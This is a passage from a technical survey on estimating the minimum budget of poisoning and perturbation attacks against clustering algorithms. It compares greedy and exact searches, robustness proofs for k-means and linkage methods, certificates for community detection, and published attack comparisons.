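
A greedy search that reruns the clustering for each candidate doesn't find this attack. One point in the wide gap has no effect, because at least one of the remaining gaps is still too wide to link. One point between the small clusters joins them, so the search selects it. The second point can't join the large clusters alone, so the ARI stays at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, the true minimum budget is 2, but the greedy search fails with 2 points.

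*Bridge (Soft)* partly fixes this weakness by giving credit for unfinished bridges. Another remedy is to add points in pairs or small groups, though the number of combinations grows quickly.

Statisticians have studied the same difficulty in a related problem, finding the few data points whose removal most changes a result. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example where the task is to remove the three of five points that most change the slope of a fitted line. A greedy search starts with the single most influential point, which isn't in the best set. The best set is the three leftmost points. Removing them flattens the line completely, although each has less influence alone than the point the greedy search starts with.

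For a line through data centred on zero, removing a set S changes the slope by

Σ wᵢ/(T − Σ cᵢ), with both sums over the points in S.

Here wᵢ is point i's horizontal position times its vertical distance from the fitted line, cᵢ is its squared horizontal position, and T is the sum of cᵢ over all the data. Each removal shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of the others, so the best set of three doesn't have to contain the best set of two.

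Testing every set is hopeless even for small problems. Konrad and Kuschnig estimate that checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second each. Their own method finds the best set of size k without doing so:

1. Guess the largest possible change, η.
2. Give each point the score wᵢ + ηcᵢ and select the k highest.
3. Calculate the change from removing those points and use it as the new η.
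4. Repeat until the selected set stays the same.

They prove that this always ends with an optimal set. Running it for k = 1, 2, 3, ... until the change reaches a threshold would give the exact minimum number of removals. However, the method works only when the result is a ratio of two sums. A clustering score doesn't have that form, because moving one point can make a whole group switch clusters.

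Greedy search often does well. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting whether removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a regression result. Methods that measured each point's influence once and added up the largest values sometimes missed removals that could do this, because outliers can hide one another's effects. A greedy method that recalculated the influences after each removal passed every test.

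The two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues asked whether some small set reverses the conclusion, while Konrad and Kuschnig asked for the most influential set of a given size. A greedy search can miss the most influential set and still find one that reverses the conclusion.

Once a search has found a small set, one rerun is enough to confirm it. Huang and colleagues cite a study of small loans in which removing 15 of more than 16,500 households produced a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Trying every set of 16 households, at one second per set, would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

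### Whether a penalty finds the smallest attack

With Cinà and colleagues' penalty weight of 1/(255 · n · d), changing every entry by 1 adds a penalty equal to only about 0.004 of AMI, so the penalty does little to limit the changes the search makes.

The MNIST experiments with one altered image show how small the incentive is. With 400 images of 784 pixels and values up to 255, this weight makes the penalty for completely rewriting one image 1/400, or 0.0025. If the two clusters are equal in size and 12 images from one have switched, switching a thirteenth lowers the AMI by about 0.010. Rewriting a whole image to switch 13 others would therefore score better than changing a single pixel to switch 12.

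The penalty also has little effect on the search while it runs, since a difference of 0.004 changes the odds of building on a candidate by only about 0.4%. The mutation and zeroing rates affect the number of altered pixels much more directly, so a reported effort partly reflects the search settings.

Repeated runs confirm that the attacks aren't all minimal. For the digits 2 and 3, with changes of up to 147, all 20 runs switched 12 images, but the number of altered pixels averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 7.6. Any run that used more pixels than another to do the same damage didn't find the smallest attack. The lowest pixel count among the 20 runs would be the best upper bound on the minimum, but Cinà and colleagues don't report it.

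A heavier penalty isn't a general solution, because even a carefully chosen weight can miss the minimum budget. Suppose the worst possible scores are as follows:

| Points added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the minimum budget is 2. But an attacker who minimises the score plus λ times the number of points never chooses two points, whatever the value of λ. Two points beat none only if λ is below 0.1, and they beat four only if λ is above 0.2. The attacker chooses five points if λ is below 0.1, four if it is between 0.1 and 0.15, and none if it is larger. This happens because the damage accelerates after the third point, as it often does when a cluster switches all at once.

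### Searching directly for the smallest change

To find a minimum budget, the search should rank every attack that reaches the threshold above every attack that doesn't. It should then rank successful attacks from smallest to largest and failed attacks from most to least damaging. Cinà and colleagues' genetic search could use this ranking instead of the penalised score, which would remove the need to choose a weight.

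The experimenter can then *prune* a successful attack by undoing one change at a time, rerunning the clustering, and keeping the reversal if the score stays at or below the threshold. One pass over an attack on 30 pixels takes 30 queries. Pruning continues until undoing any single change would make the attack fail. A smaller attack may still exist, because the attack can survive undoing two changes together even when undoing either one alone would make it fail.

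Research on classifiers offers models for a direct search. Gupta and colleagues define their quantity as the minimum number of label changes, and prove that deciding whether it lies below a given number is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems efficiently. They therefore calculate an upper bound:

1. Add so many copies of the target point, with the label the attacker wants, that they outnumber the training data.
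2. Train a classifier on the result.
3. If it gives the target the desired label, count the original training points that it gets wrong.

Changing the labels of exactly those points makes the classifier fit all the poisoned data, so their number is an upper bound on the minimum budget. The researchers train ten classifiers and keep the smallest count. On the handwritten digits, the bound averaged 10.8 labels out of 1,404, and in one case changing two labels was enough to change the prediction from 0 to 4.

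However, the definition requires only that *some* linear classifier fit the changed labels and give the target the desired label, and the victim's training may produce a different classifier. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the poisoned digits, the target got the desired label only 17% of the time, though the figure was at least 93% on eight of their fifteen datasets. A bound from a simplified problem therefore needs a test on the real system before it counts as a budget that breaks that system.

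Suya and colleagues add poisoning points one at a time, so the number need not be fixed in advance. They first choose a target model that meets the attacker's goal. At each step, they train a model on the clean data and the poisoning points added so far, then add the point on which that model's loss most exceeds the target's. The attack can stop at a set number of points, at a required accuracy, or when the model is close enough to the target. Because each step trains a new model, one run gives a result for every budget up to the total it added.

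The stopping rule makes a large difference to the estimated budget. One attack on the income classifier stopped at 2,097 points, when the model was very close to the target. Accuracy on the chosen group had already fallen to 0.7% at about 1,260 points. If success means an accuracy below 1%, the final count overstates the budget by about two thirds.

Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of points needed, but only for reaching the chosen model. Another model might do the same harm with fewer points. A lower bound for a clustering attack that aims for one particular wrong grouping would have the same limitation, since many other groupings may also score below the threshold.

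### When the budget has two limits

When an attacker has one limit on the number of changes and another on their size, the answer is a *frontier*, the set of pairs of limits that just break the clustering. If k is the number of altered points and δ is the largest permitted change to any entry, the frontier can be written as

K(δ) = the smallest k for which some attack within both limits reaches the threshold.

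The minimum k cannot rise as δ grows. If altering 20 points by up to 0.2 is enough, an attacker who may alter 30 points by up to 0.3 can also succeed. The best-so-far rule must therefore apply to both k and δ, so that a success at one pair of limits counts as a success at every pair in which both limits are at least as large. The experimenter then reads off the smallest successful k for each δ.

Cinà and colleagues' one-image attacks give a rough idea of what a frontier looks like. The two limits are the number of pixels altered and the largest change to a pixel, and the figures are averages over 20 runs.

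| Cap on change, share of pixel range | MNIST 2 and 3: pixels altered | Images switched | Digits 8 and 9: pixels altered | Images switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 29% | 151 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| About 58% | 30 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| No cap | 29 | 14.3 | 4 | 21 |

On MNIST, doubling the permitted change cut the number of altered pixels by four fifths, but removing the cap made almost no further difference. On Digits, each relaxation of the cap reduced the number by several pixels. Reporting a single pair of limits from either experiment would hide these patterns. The true frontiers probably lie lower, because these are average sizes from a search that only weakly favored small attacks.

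Measuring a full frontier by testing every pair of limits takes many clusterings. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 values of each limit on FashionMNIST, with five repeats and 110 queries per attack, which comes to 220,000 clusterings for each algorithm. An experimenter who wants only the frontier can start from the largest k and the smallest δ, then reduce k after each success and raise δ after each failure. On a 20-by-20 grid, this takes at most 39 pairs instead of 400. Like bisection, this method can go wrong if the search fails at a budget where a successful attack exists, so the pairs just below the frontier should get extra runs.

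In the obfuscation experiment, Biggio and colleagues varied the limit on how far each 3 could move but not the number of 3s altered, which was always 100. They suggested that a smarter attacker could turn a few of the 3s into bridges and leave the rest unchanged, but left testing this to future work. If so, the distance needed might still be about 3, but the attacker could alter far fewer than 100 images.

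## Proving that a smaller budget cannot suffice

A better search for attacks can only lower the estimate of the minimum budget. Showing that some number of points is too few requires a proof about the algorithm and the data. Such proofs exist for several clustering methods, but they all rest on assumptions about things like where the attacker may put points, how well separated the clusters are, or how the clustering algorithm is initialized.

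### A k-means example with two answers

Suppose 50 points lie at 0 and 50 at 10, and k-means has to form two clusters. The attacker adds one point at a position M, somewhere to the right of 10. Each point belongs to its nearest centre, so on a line the clusters are always intervals, and only two solutions are possible:

- The 0s form one cluster, and the 10s share the other with the new point. The cost, which is the sum of squared distances to the centres, is (50/51)(M − 10)².
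- All 100 clean points form one cluster, and the new point has the other to itself. The cost is 100 · 5² = 2,500.

The second solution has a lower objective value when (M − 10)² exceeds 2,550, that is, when M exceeds about 60.5. One point is then enough to merge the groups, so the minimum budget is 1.

Suppose that injected points must lie between 0 and 10. A cluster containing both the 0s and the 10s would be an interval covering all the data, leaving the second cluster empty. Splitting this data into two clusters always gives a lower objective than keeping it in one, so no number of injected points can merge the groups, and the minimum budget is infinite.

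Between these extremes, the budget depends on how far to the right the attacker may go:

| Injected points may lie between 0 and | Number that merges the groups |
|---|---|
| 10 | none is enough |
| 11 | 20,000 |
| 20 | 51 |
| 30 | 8 |
| 40 | 3 |
| 60 | 2 |
| 61 | 1 |

The figure for a limit of 11 comes from injecting 10,000 points at 10 and 10,000 at 11. The others come from putting every injected point at the limit. All the figures are upper bounds, and the last two are exact. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 makes an impossible attack possible, though only with a very large number of injected points.

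This analysis concerns the best k-means solution, which the software may not find. The software usually runs *Lloyd's method*, which alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. Suppose M is 100 and the centres start at 0 and 10. The second centre moves to 11.8, no point changes cluster, and the procedure stops. The sum of squared distances is then 7,941, although merging the groups would reduce it to 2,500. From this start, the groups stay in separate clusters until M exceeds 520.

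With k-means++, which tends to pick distant points as starting centres, about 65% of single runs merge the groups when M is 100. An analyst who runs it ten times and keeps the result with the lowest k-means objective will almost certainly get the merged groups. Restarting k-means to find a better solution therefore helps the attacker in this example.

### Breakdown and dissolution

In this example, the breakdown point of k-means is 1/101, because one of the two centres moves with the added point, however far away that point is. But single-linkage has no centres to move, and even for methods that have them, the breakdown point doesn't show which clusters an attack has destroyed.

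Hennig's dissolution point avoids both problems. It compares an original cluster C with the clusters the algorithm finds when it is rerun with added points, counting only the clean points in each. The Jaccard similarity between C and a new cluster D is |C ∩ D|/|C ∪ D|. C dissolves if no new cluster has a similarity above 1/2 to it, and its dissolution point is the smallest share of added points that can cause this. As *Some issues in robust clustering* (2023) points out, some clusters in a dataset may dissolve while others survive.

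In the example, the merged cluster has a similarity of 50/100 to each original group, so both dissolve. If the groups had 60 and 40 points, the larger would survive with a similarity of 60/100 and only the smaller would dissolve.

The dissolution point also gives a lower bound on a minimum budget. If a cluster D in the poisoned output has a similarity above 1/2 to an original cluster C, then D contains more than half of C, so no other cluster can match C. By the same argument, D can match only one original cluster. If no cluster has dissolved, these matched pairs share more than half of the clean points, so matched accuracy against the clean output is above 0.5. Proving that g added points cannot dissolve any cluster therefore also proves that the minimum budget for lowering accuracy to 0.5 or below exceeds g. The reverse doesn't hold, because a cluster of 10 points among 1,000 can dissolve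 while accuracy stays at 0.99.

Hennig's other criterion is *isolation robustness*. A method lacks it if some fixed number of added points can join clusters no matter how far apart the clusters are.

### Results for common methods

k-means with a fixed number of clusters lacks isolation robustness. Moving the two groups farther apart only means that the attacker has to put the one added point farther away.

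Squaring the distances exaggerates the influence of outliers. In *Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means*, Garcia-Escudero and Gordaliza (1999) found that a gentler penalty isn't enough to fix the problem, even if it grows no faster than the distance itself. In the example, using plain distances (k-medians) gives a total distance of M − 10 if the groups stay apart and 500 if they merge. The groups merge once M passes 510, so the attacker still needs only one point.

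*Trimmed k-means* discards a fixed number of points, t, chosen to minimize the k-means objective on the rest. Suppose t is less than 50. If the attacker adds at most t points, the algorithm can discard them all and bring the objective to zero. Merging the groups can't bring it to zero unless the algorithm discards one of them entirely, which would take more than t points. If the attacker adds t + 1 points in one distant place, at least one remains after trimming, and the groups merge. The minimum budget is therefore t + 1. Trimming also discards t genuine points when nobody attacks.

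Real clusters are less tidy, so proofs about them need more assumptions. Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A robust method for cluster analysis*, study a trimmed method that minimizes the spread within clusters. They prove that the method discards a sufficiently distant replaced point, because keeping it would produce more spread than any solution that leaves it out. But they construct data in which the mean of a two-point cluster can lie arbitrarily far away. They therefore define a restricted breakdown point, which covers only data with a separation property.

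A Gaussian mixture treats each cluster as a bell-shaped distribution. If the number of clusters is fixed and their spreads can't shrink to zero, one distant point ruins the fit for the same reason as in k-means. Fitting that point with an existing cluster lowers the log-likelihood without limit as the point moves away, while giving it its own cluster lowers it by only a limited amount. Adding a noise component that assigns the same small density to every position prevents this, because it limits how much a point that no cluster fits can lower the log-likelihood.

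Letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters can also prevent dissolution, because outliers can then form new clusters without displacing the old ones. *Some issues in robust clustering* cautions that this can formally prevent dissolution while producing meaningless clusters, and that labelling the outliers as noise may be more useful.

For linkage methods, the result depends on the stopping rule. Suppose the analyst cuts the dendrogram at a fixed distance c. In single-linkage, g added points can bridge a gap of at most (g + 1)c, so they cannot merge clusters that are farther apart than that. In complete-linkage, no cluster can be wider than c, so added points can never merge clusters more than c apart, although they may still split a cluster. If the analyst instead stops when K clusters remain, both methods lose this protection, because K − 1 distant added points can each form their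 own cluster, leaving only one for all the original data.

### Why k-means looks fragile in one theory and robust in another

*Clustering Oligarchies* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2013) finds that k-means resists small sets of added points when the data are well clustered, while linkage methods do not. This seems to contradict the discussion above. The paper calls an influential small set an *oligarchy*.

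The difference arises because Ackerman and colleagues assume that all points, including the attacker's, lie within a distance of 1 of one another. They acknowledge that without this limit, a single outlier can radically change the result of every standard method they study.

The two-group example shows how the methods differ. The table gives the position beyond which one injected point merges the groups when the algorithm has to return two clusters:

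| Method | 50 points per group | 5,000 points per group |
|---|---|---|
| Single-, average- or complete-linkage | 20 | 20 |
| k-means | 60.5 | 510 |
| k-medians | 510 | 50,010 |

The linkage methods merge whichever two clusters are closest. Once the new point is more than 10 away from the 10s, the original groups merge first, however many points they contain. In k-means, merging larger groups increases the objective more, so the outlier has to be farther away. If nothing may lie beyond 30, the attacker needs more points as the groups grow. Eight points at 30 are enough for groups of 50, while groups of 5,000 take 715, and the linkage methods need only one in both cases.

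Ackerman and colleagues prove a bound on the damage to k-means. Let Y be the clean data and O the added points. The K clusters in Y have a diameter of at most s, distances between clusters are more than α times the distances within them, and no cluster contains more than a share β of Y. Then the share of clean pairs that change between together and apart is at most

(8/α²) · (1 + 4|O|/(s²|Y|)) + 2Kβ².

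This share is one minus the Rand index. For two equal clusters, the last term alone is 1, so the bound doesn't rule out anything.

The theorem does little better with more clusters. Suppose 10,000 points form ten equal clusters, each 0.02 wide, with gaps of just over 0.8 between them. This data is extremely well clustered, and the bound on the fraction of pairs that change is 0.205 + 0.005|O|, so adding 19 points can't push the Rand index below 0.7. But merging the ten clusters into groups of four, three and three gives a Rand index of 0.76 and an ARI of only 0.35. The theorem doesn't rule out 19 points causing this merge, so it gives no lower bound on the minimum budget for an ARI of 0.5. The bound is clearly loose, since it allows 20.5% of pairs to change even when the attacker adds nothing.

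For linkage methods, Ackerman and colleagues prove that datasets exist in which K − 1 added points put all the clean data into one cluster, however large and well separated the original clusters are. The added points have to be farther from the clean data than the clean points are from one another, so the attacker needs free space. The dataset with ten clusters can have such space if there are enough features. For example, if its clean points all lie within 0.85 of one another, nine added points about 0.9 from them and from each other would make linkage methods put all 10,000 clean points in one cluster.

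The theorem on k-means assumes that the software finds the best solution. A second theorem covers Lloyd's method with random starting points, provided the analyst does many runs and keeps the one with the lowest k-means objective. For ten equal clusters and 95% confidence, its formula requires about 80,000 runs. Directly calculating the chance that the ten starting points fall in ten different clusters lowers this to about 10,000. The guarantee no longer holds if the starting points are chosen to be as far apart as possible, because they will then include the outliers.

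### How many points move a centre

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves sharper bounds for a simpler system with a single centre. The system treats a new data point as normal if it lies within a distance r of the centre, then updates the centre to include it. The attacker tries to move the centre towards a malicious point until the system accepts that point.

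The best attack adds each point at the edge of the accepted region, on the side facing the target. If the system remembers everything and started with n points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least

n(e^D − 1)

added points. If it keeps a fixed window of n points, and each new point replaces one with the average position, the number is only

nD.

A shift of two radii therefore takes about 6.39n points in the first case and 2n in the second, or 6,389 and 2,000 points when n = 1,000. The first system is harder to attack because each new point has less influence as the data accumulate, but this also makes it slow to adapt to genuine changes.

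These shifts are possible only because the accepted region moves with the centre. If the system checked all points against the original region, the mean could never leave that region, so it could not shift by two radii.

No simple formula covers the rule of discarding the nearest existing point instead of an average one, so Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on 100 points with between 2 and 100 features. The centre still moved steadily, and it moved faster with more features. In tests on real web traffic with 250 training points, the attack progressed at about half the speed given by the formula for a fixed window.

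A limit on the attacker's share of the traffic is much more effective. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points and the system accepts all the genuine ones, the expected shift never exceeds ν/(1 − ν) radii. A shift of D radii therefore requires a share of at least D/(1 + D), which is two thirds for D = 2. Applying their formula to a window of 1,000 points gives:

| Attacker's share of new points | Largest expected shift, in radii | Injected points for a shift of 2 |
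|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | never reached |
| 50% | 1 | never reached |
| 70% | 2.33 | about 4,500 |
| 80% | 4 | about 2,800 |
| 100% | no limit | 2,000 |

An attacker with a 5% share can continue for years without succeeding, so a budget stated only as a number of points would be meaningless here.

As the centre moves, the system may start rejecting genuine points, which increases the attacker's influence. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a system that returns to a safe state if the share of genuine points it rejects exceeds *a*. With ν at 5% and *a* at 0.1%, the largest expected shift is only 0.054 radii.

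These bounds assume that the genuine data don't drift and that their average is the original centre. They limit only the expected shift, so an individual attack can do somewhat better by luck. With several centres, the bounds could apply to each one separately only if the software rejected distant points, which ordinary k-means doesn't do.

### Guarantees for mixtures

Some proofs cover whole clusterings by assuming that each clean point is a cluster centre plus random error. The attacker may add arbitrary points after seeing the data.

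Jana, Yang and Kulkarni (2023), in *Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees*, modify Lloyd's method by computing each new centre from the median of each feature instead of the mean. An attacker has to supply about half of a cluster's points to move its median arbitrarily far. They prove that the method tolerates outliers as long as there are fewer of them than points in the smallest cluster and the centres are far enough apart.

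The required distance between centres grows with the square root of the number of features, and it also grows as the attacker's budget approaches the limit. If the smallest cluster has 1,000 points, the theorem requires ten times as much distance to tolerate 990 outliers as it does to tolerate none.

That proof assumes large errors are very rare, as in a bell curve. *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models* (Jana, Fan and Kulkarni, 2024) allows them to be much more common. Its method updates a centre by finding the most central point of the cluster, discarding the points farthest from it and averaging the rest. It too tolerates almost as many outliers as there are points in the smallest cluster.

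For well-separated data, this limit is close to the best possible, because the lower and upper bounds nearly meet at the size of the smallest cluster. An attacker who can add that many points can build a rival cluster of the same size, and an algorithm that must return K clusters has no basis for choosing the genuine one.

However, the guarantee holds only if the initial grouping is already right for more than half of the points in every cluster, or if each initial centre is closer to its true position than about half the distance between clusters. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni provide a method for finding such a start, but their proof for this method allows far fewer outliers. If α is the smallest cluster's share of n points, the limits are nα²/32 for two clusters and nα²/(64K) for K > 2 clusters.

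With 10,000 points and two clusters that each have at least 45% of them, the limit is 63 outliers, although the later stage would tolerate almost 4,500. With ten clusters that each have at least 9%, the limit is 0.13, so the theorem doesn't cover even one outlier unless the dataset has at least about 79,000 points. These numbers don't show that 64 outliers in the first case, or one in the second, would break the method. Jana, Fan and Kulkarni say they didn't try to optimise them.

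The initial search also becomes impractical as the number of clusters, K, grows, because the bound on its running time grows exponentially with K. Ordinary Lloyd's method cannot replace the search, because it can fail even without an attack. In one constructed example with three equal groups, one of them far from the others, a small share of wrong starting labels pulls the middle centre away until its cluster is empty. If the software replaces that centre with a random point from the distant group, it never recovers the middle group.

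Both papers leave constants in their theorems unspecified, so an analyst can't use them to calculate a number of points that is certainly too small for a particular dataset. The theorems describe how the tolerated budget grows, and they apply only if the data follow the assumed model.

### Certificates for community detection

A *certificate* is a guarantee computed for one particular dataset. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, produce certificates for networks in which the attacker adds or removes edges. Their method works with any community detection algorithm:

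1. Choose a set of nodes and ask whether they all belong to the same community.
2. Change the network at random. By default, each pair of nodes has a 30% chance of gaining an edge if it has none, or losing the one it has.
3. Run the algorithm on the changed network and record the answer.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the majority answer.
5. Calculate a lower bound on the probability of that answer, and from this the number of edges, L, that an attacker could change without reversing it.

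An attack on a few edges is hard to distinguish from random changes to the network. If almost all noisy copies of a network give the same answer, most noisy copies of a slightly different network must give it too.

At these settings and the default confidence of 99.9%, the largest L the formula can give is 14 edges, which requires all 10,000 runs to agree. With 100,000 runs, the maximum would be 21. Jia and colleagues prove that no value larger than the formula's L is possible without further assumptions about the algorithm, because for any larger change, some algorithm with the same voting pattern would give a different answer or a tie. Less noise keeps the answers more accurate when there is no attack, but the certificates then weaken faster as the number of changed edges grows.

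They tested the method on networks of emails, research co-authors and Amazon products, using *Louvain*, a popular algorithm that looks for communities with many internal edges. In each network, the attacker controlled 100 random nodes and could change only the edges between them. The noise was presumably confined to pairs of these nodes, since changing 30% of all pairs in the co-author network would add about 15 billion edges. If so, the certificates don't cover an attacker who can change other edges.

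The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so an attacker might still fool a single run of Louvain with fewer than L changes. It also covers only the chosen nodes. Testing many pairs would show how many are safe, but the answers might not form a clustering, because the vote could put A with B and B with C yet separate A from C. Jia and colleagues leave open how to build communities from the votes, so their certificates don't give a minimum budget for a score such as ARI.

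### Altered points and convex clustering

If small movements of existing points can gradually turn one dataset into another that the algorithm groups differently, the output must change at some step, however small the steps are. *When is Clustering Perturbation Robust?* (2016) proves the stronger result that no clustering algorithm can withstand small changes on all data without violating more basic requirements. This holds even if up to two thirds of all pairs of points are allowed to switch between sharing a cluster and being in different clusters. A useful guarantee against such changes therefore has to assume something about the structure of the data.

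The assumption also has to suit the algorithm. *Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) gives an example in which each point in one group is wrongly recorded as identical to one point in another group, and all other similarities are correct. Single-, average- and complete-linkage all start by joining these false pairs and end up with very large errors. With 100 points, 50 of the 4,950 similarities are wrong, or about 1%. The paper's own linkage algorithm succeeds on such data.

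Zheng and Li study convex clustering, which gives each point x its own centre y and minimises

½ Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² + γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖,

where the second sum covers all pairs and the weights w control how strongly each pair is pulled together. Points whose centres coincide belong to the same cluster. An existing theorem gives conditions under which this recovers a given grouping exactly. Zheng and Li apply those conditions to the altered data. If the original grouping still satisfies them, the attack hasn't changed it.

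For two clusters of n points each, with every weight equal to 1, the conditions are that the setting γ is at least the largest distance within a cluster divided by n, and less than the distance between the cluster means divided by 2n.

Take the 50 points at 0 and 50 at 10 again, with γ = 0.05, and let the attacker move every point by up to δ. Points in the same group are then at most 2δ apart, and the group means are at least 10 − 2δ apart. The conditions become

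2δ/50 ≤ 0.05 and (10 − 2δ)/100 > 0.05,

and both hold when δ is at most 1.25. Even an attacker who alters all 100 points can't change a single cluster assignment within that limit.

At δ = 1.26, the attacker can move half of each group left and the other half right. This splits each group in two and lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.49. Since the proof rules out changes up to 1.25, the smallest change that brings the ARI below 0.5 is just above 1.25 for an attacker who may alter every point.

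The guarantee depends on the weights staying fixed. Analysts often calculate them from the distances between points. The attacker can then change the weights too, so the conditions have to hold for the new weights. The sudden drop in ARI also depends on how the software compares centres. After the attack at 1.26, the centres of the two halves of each group are only 0.02 apart. Software that treats such close centres as equal would still report the original two clusters, and the attacker would need a larger change.

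## Comparing attacks that assume different knowledge and budgets

To rank two attacks by minimum budget, an experimenter has to run both on the same data and algorithm, with the same score, threshold, constraints and amount of searching. Otherwise, an attack that breaks a clustering with 10 points may need fewer than one that takes 50 only because it had more information, looser constraints or more time to search. One published comparison of two clustering attacks meets only some of these conditions, and the unmet ones change which attack ranks higher.

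### One comparison, line by line

Cinà and colleagues compared their genetic search with the older one-point attack from *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, using a largely similar set-up. Both attacks altered only the point nearest to the other cluster's centre, and both were run against the same algorithm on the same data. Their re-run of the older attack gave the same counts as the original paper in all six tests, so they evidently ran it correctly.

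These are the main results for Ward's method on MNIST. The "clipped" rows show the older attack with its pixel values forced into the valid range. "Same cap" means the genetic attack could change a pixel by up to the older attack's limit. The genetic attack's figures are averages over 20 runs.

| Digits | Attack | Pixels changed | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Images switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | One-point | 413 | 872.8 | 146.8 | 2 |
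| 3 and 2 | One-point, clipped | 412 | 828.2 | 146.8 | 2 |
| 3 and 2 | Genetic, same cap | 30 | 479.1 | 145.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 and 1 | One-point | 152 | 585.3 | 159.7 | 11 |
| 4 and 1 | One-point, clipped | 151 | 463.2 | 131.7 | 9 |
| 4 and 1 | Genetic, half the cap | 117 | 528.4 | 79.8 | 9.1 |
| 4 and 1 | Genetic, same cap | 75 | 782.7 | 159.3 | 12.0 |

On digits 3 and 2, the genetic attack does better than the older one on every measure. It switches six times as many images between clusters with a smaller change. The ARI, calculated from the counts, falls to 0.88 under the genetic attack and 0.98 under the older one. At a threshold of 0.9, altering one image is therefore enough for the genetic attack but not for the older one.

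Neither attack is clearly better on digits 4 and 1. At the same cap, the genetic attack changes about half as many pixels, but its ℓ2 size is a third larger because it changes each pixel more heavily. Which attack uses the smaller budget therefore depends on whether we count pixels or measure Euclidean distance. The genetic attack also switches 12.0 images on average, against 11 for the other attack, but the standard deviation is 4.5. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 1.0, as large as the difference.

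Cinà and colleagues write that their attack could match or exceed the older attack's count with half the cap. On this pair, their attack at half the cap gives 9.1 images, which matches the clipped version of the older attack but not the original.

Clipping reduces the number of images the older attack switches from 11 to 9, which raises the ARI from 0.89 to 0.91. If an attack must push the ARI below 0.9 to succeed, the older attack succeeds here only by using pixel values that no image file can hold. However, it was optimized without that limit and clipped afterward. If it had searched only within the valid range, it might have found an image that switched all 11.

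The comparison also drops a constraint on the older attack. That attack's cap came from a limit on how much of an outlier the altered point could be, measured by its depth in the data, and the altered 3 ended up deeper than 83% of all images. Cinà and colleagues kept the cap but not the depth limit. The same cap doesn't guarantee the same depth, because a single unusual pixel can push the depth close to zero. They say the two attacks have different aims, but they could have calculated the depth of their altered images without any extra queries.

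The pixel counts also need to be compared carefully. The older attack searched for a change to each of the 784 pixels, with no penalty for the number changed, whereas the genetic attack penalises every changed pixel. Part of the gap between 413 and 30 changed pixels therefore comes from their different objectives. Pruning both attacks with the same number of queries would show how many of the 413 changes were needed.

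It's unclear whether the two attacks had equal time to search, because neither paper reports how many queries the older attack used. The genetic attack used 150 queries per run on images, 50 on hand postures and 20 on wheat seeds. The 150 doesn't include any runs used to choose the mutation rate, which on Digits, for example, Cinà and colleagues set to 0.2 at the tightest cap and 0.001 with no cap. This rate strongly affects the number of altered pixels, the measure on which the genetic attack has its largest advantage.

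The runs are harder to reproduce because the appendix lists a penalty weight of 1, while the main text gives a tiny fraction. With a weight of 1, the penalty for almost any change to an image would exceed the possible gain, so the 1 is probably a multiplier on the smaller weight.

The sizes reported in such tables can also partly reflect the cap, because a search that only weakly favours small changes tends to use as much change as the cap allows. When Cinà and colleagues doubled the cap from 0.15 to 0.30 on the wheat-seed data, the average ℓ2 size of the attack also doubled, from 0.14 to 0.28, but the same number of points switched.

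A stricter comparison counts one attack as more efficient only if it does at least as much damage and is no larger in any unit. With the older attack limited to valid pixel values, the genetic attack meets that standard in four of the six tests: MNIST 3 and 2, Digits 8 and 9, wheat seeds, and hand postures. Neither attack meets it in the two tests on digits 4 and 1, in MNIST and in Digits. The genetic attack is probably the better method, but the evidence is less one-sided than "12 images against 2" suggests.

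### What a black-box attacker still sees

Both teams call their attacks black-box because the attacker doesn't know the clustering algorithm. The attacker still has the entire dataset, already converted into features, and sees every point's cluster after each query. These attackers have two of the four kinds of knowledge in the 2013 framework (the data and the features) and can learn about the other two by watching the output.

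In malware analysis, the "black-box" attack would require having every sample that other people submitted and getting the service to recluster all of them 110 times with small changes. Few outsiders could do this. Sonic, by Villani and colleagues, instead assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm, but it runs its search entirely on a private stand-in and needs no queries to the real system. An attacker who has stolen a copy of the data and read the documentation could use Sonic, but might have no way to carry out the "black-box" attack on the live service.

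So the label doesn't order attacks from weak to strong assumptions.

### Similar data instead of the real data

Cinà and colleagues also tested an attacker who lacks the real dataset. They drew two random sets of 1,600 FashionMNIST images, prepared the attack on one and tried it on the other. The attack still lowered the clustering score. They plot the result without giving numbers, so a reader can't work out how much lacking the real dataset weakened the attack.

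They also don't explain how images altered in the first set entered the second, which matters because adding images and replacing them have different budgets. If they added the altered images, the dataset grew and the attack belongs with those that add points. If they used them to replace existing images, the damage depends partly on which images they removed.

The surrogate was nearly ideal, since it came from the same source as the real data and had the same size and the same two classes in the same proportions. FashionMNIST has 7,000 images per class, so two independent draws of 800 would share about 11% of their images. An attacker who collects malware with a few honeypots would get a smaller and more lopsided sample. In the attacks on Pleiades, the malware detector, the size of the surrogate network alone could make the attacker sacrifice too much or too little.

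A more informative test would shrink the surrogate from 1,600 images to 400 and then 100, and record how many altered images the attack needed at each size to reach the same threshold.

### An approximate distance measure

The theorem about an attacker who knows the analyst's distance measure only to within an error ζ states that the one-point attack still works "under certain conditions". Neither the statement nor the proof lists these conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack works in general.

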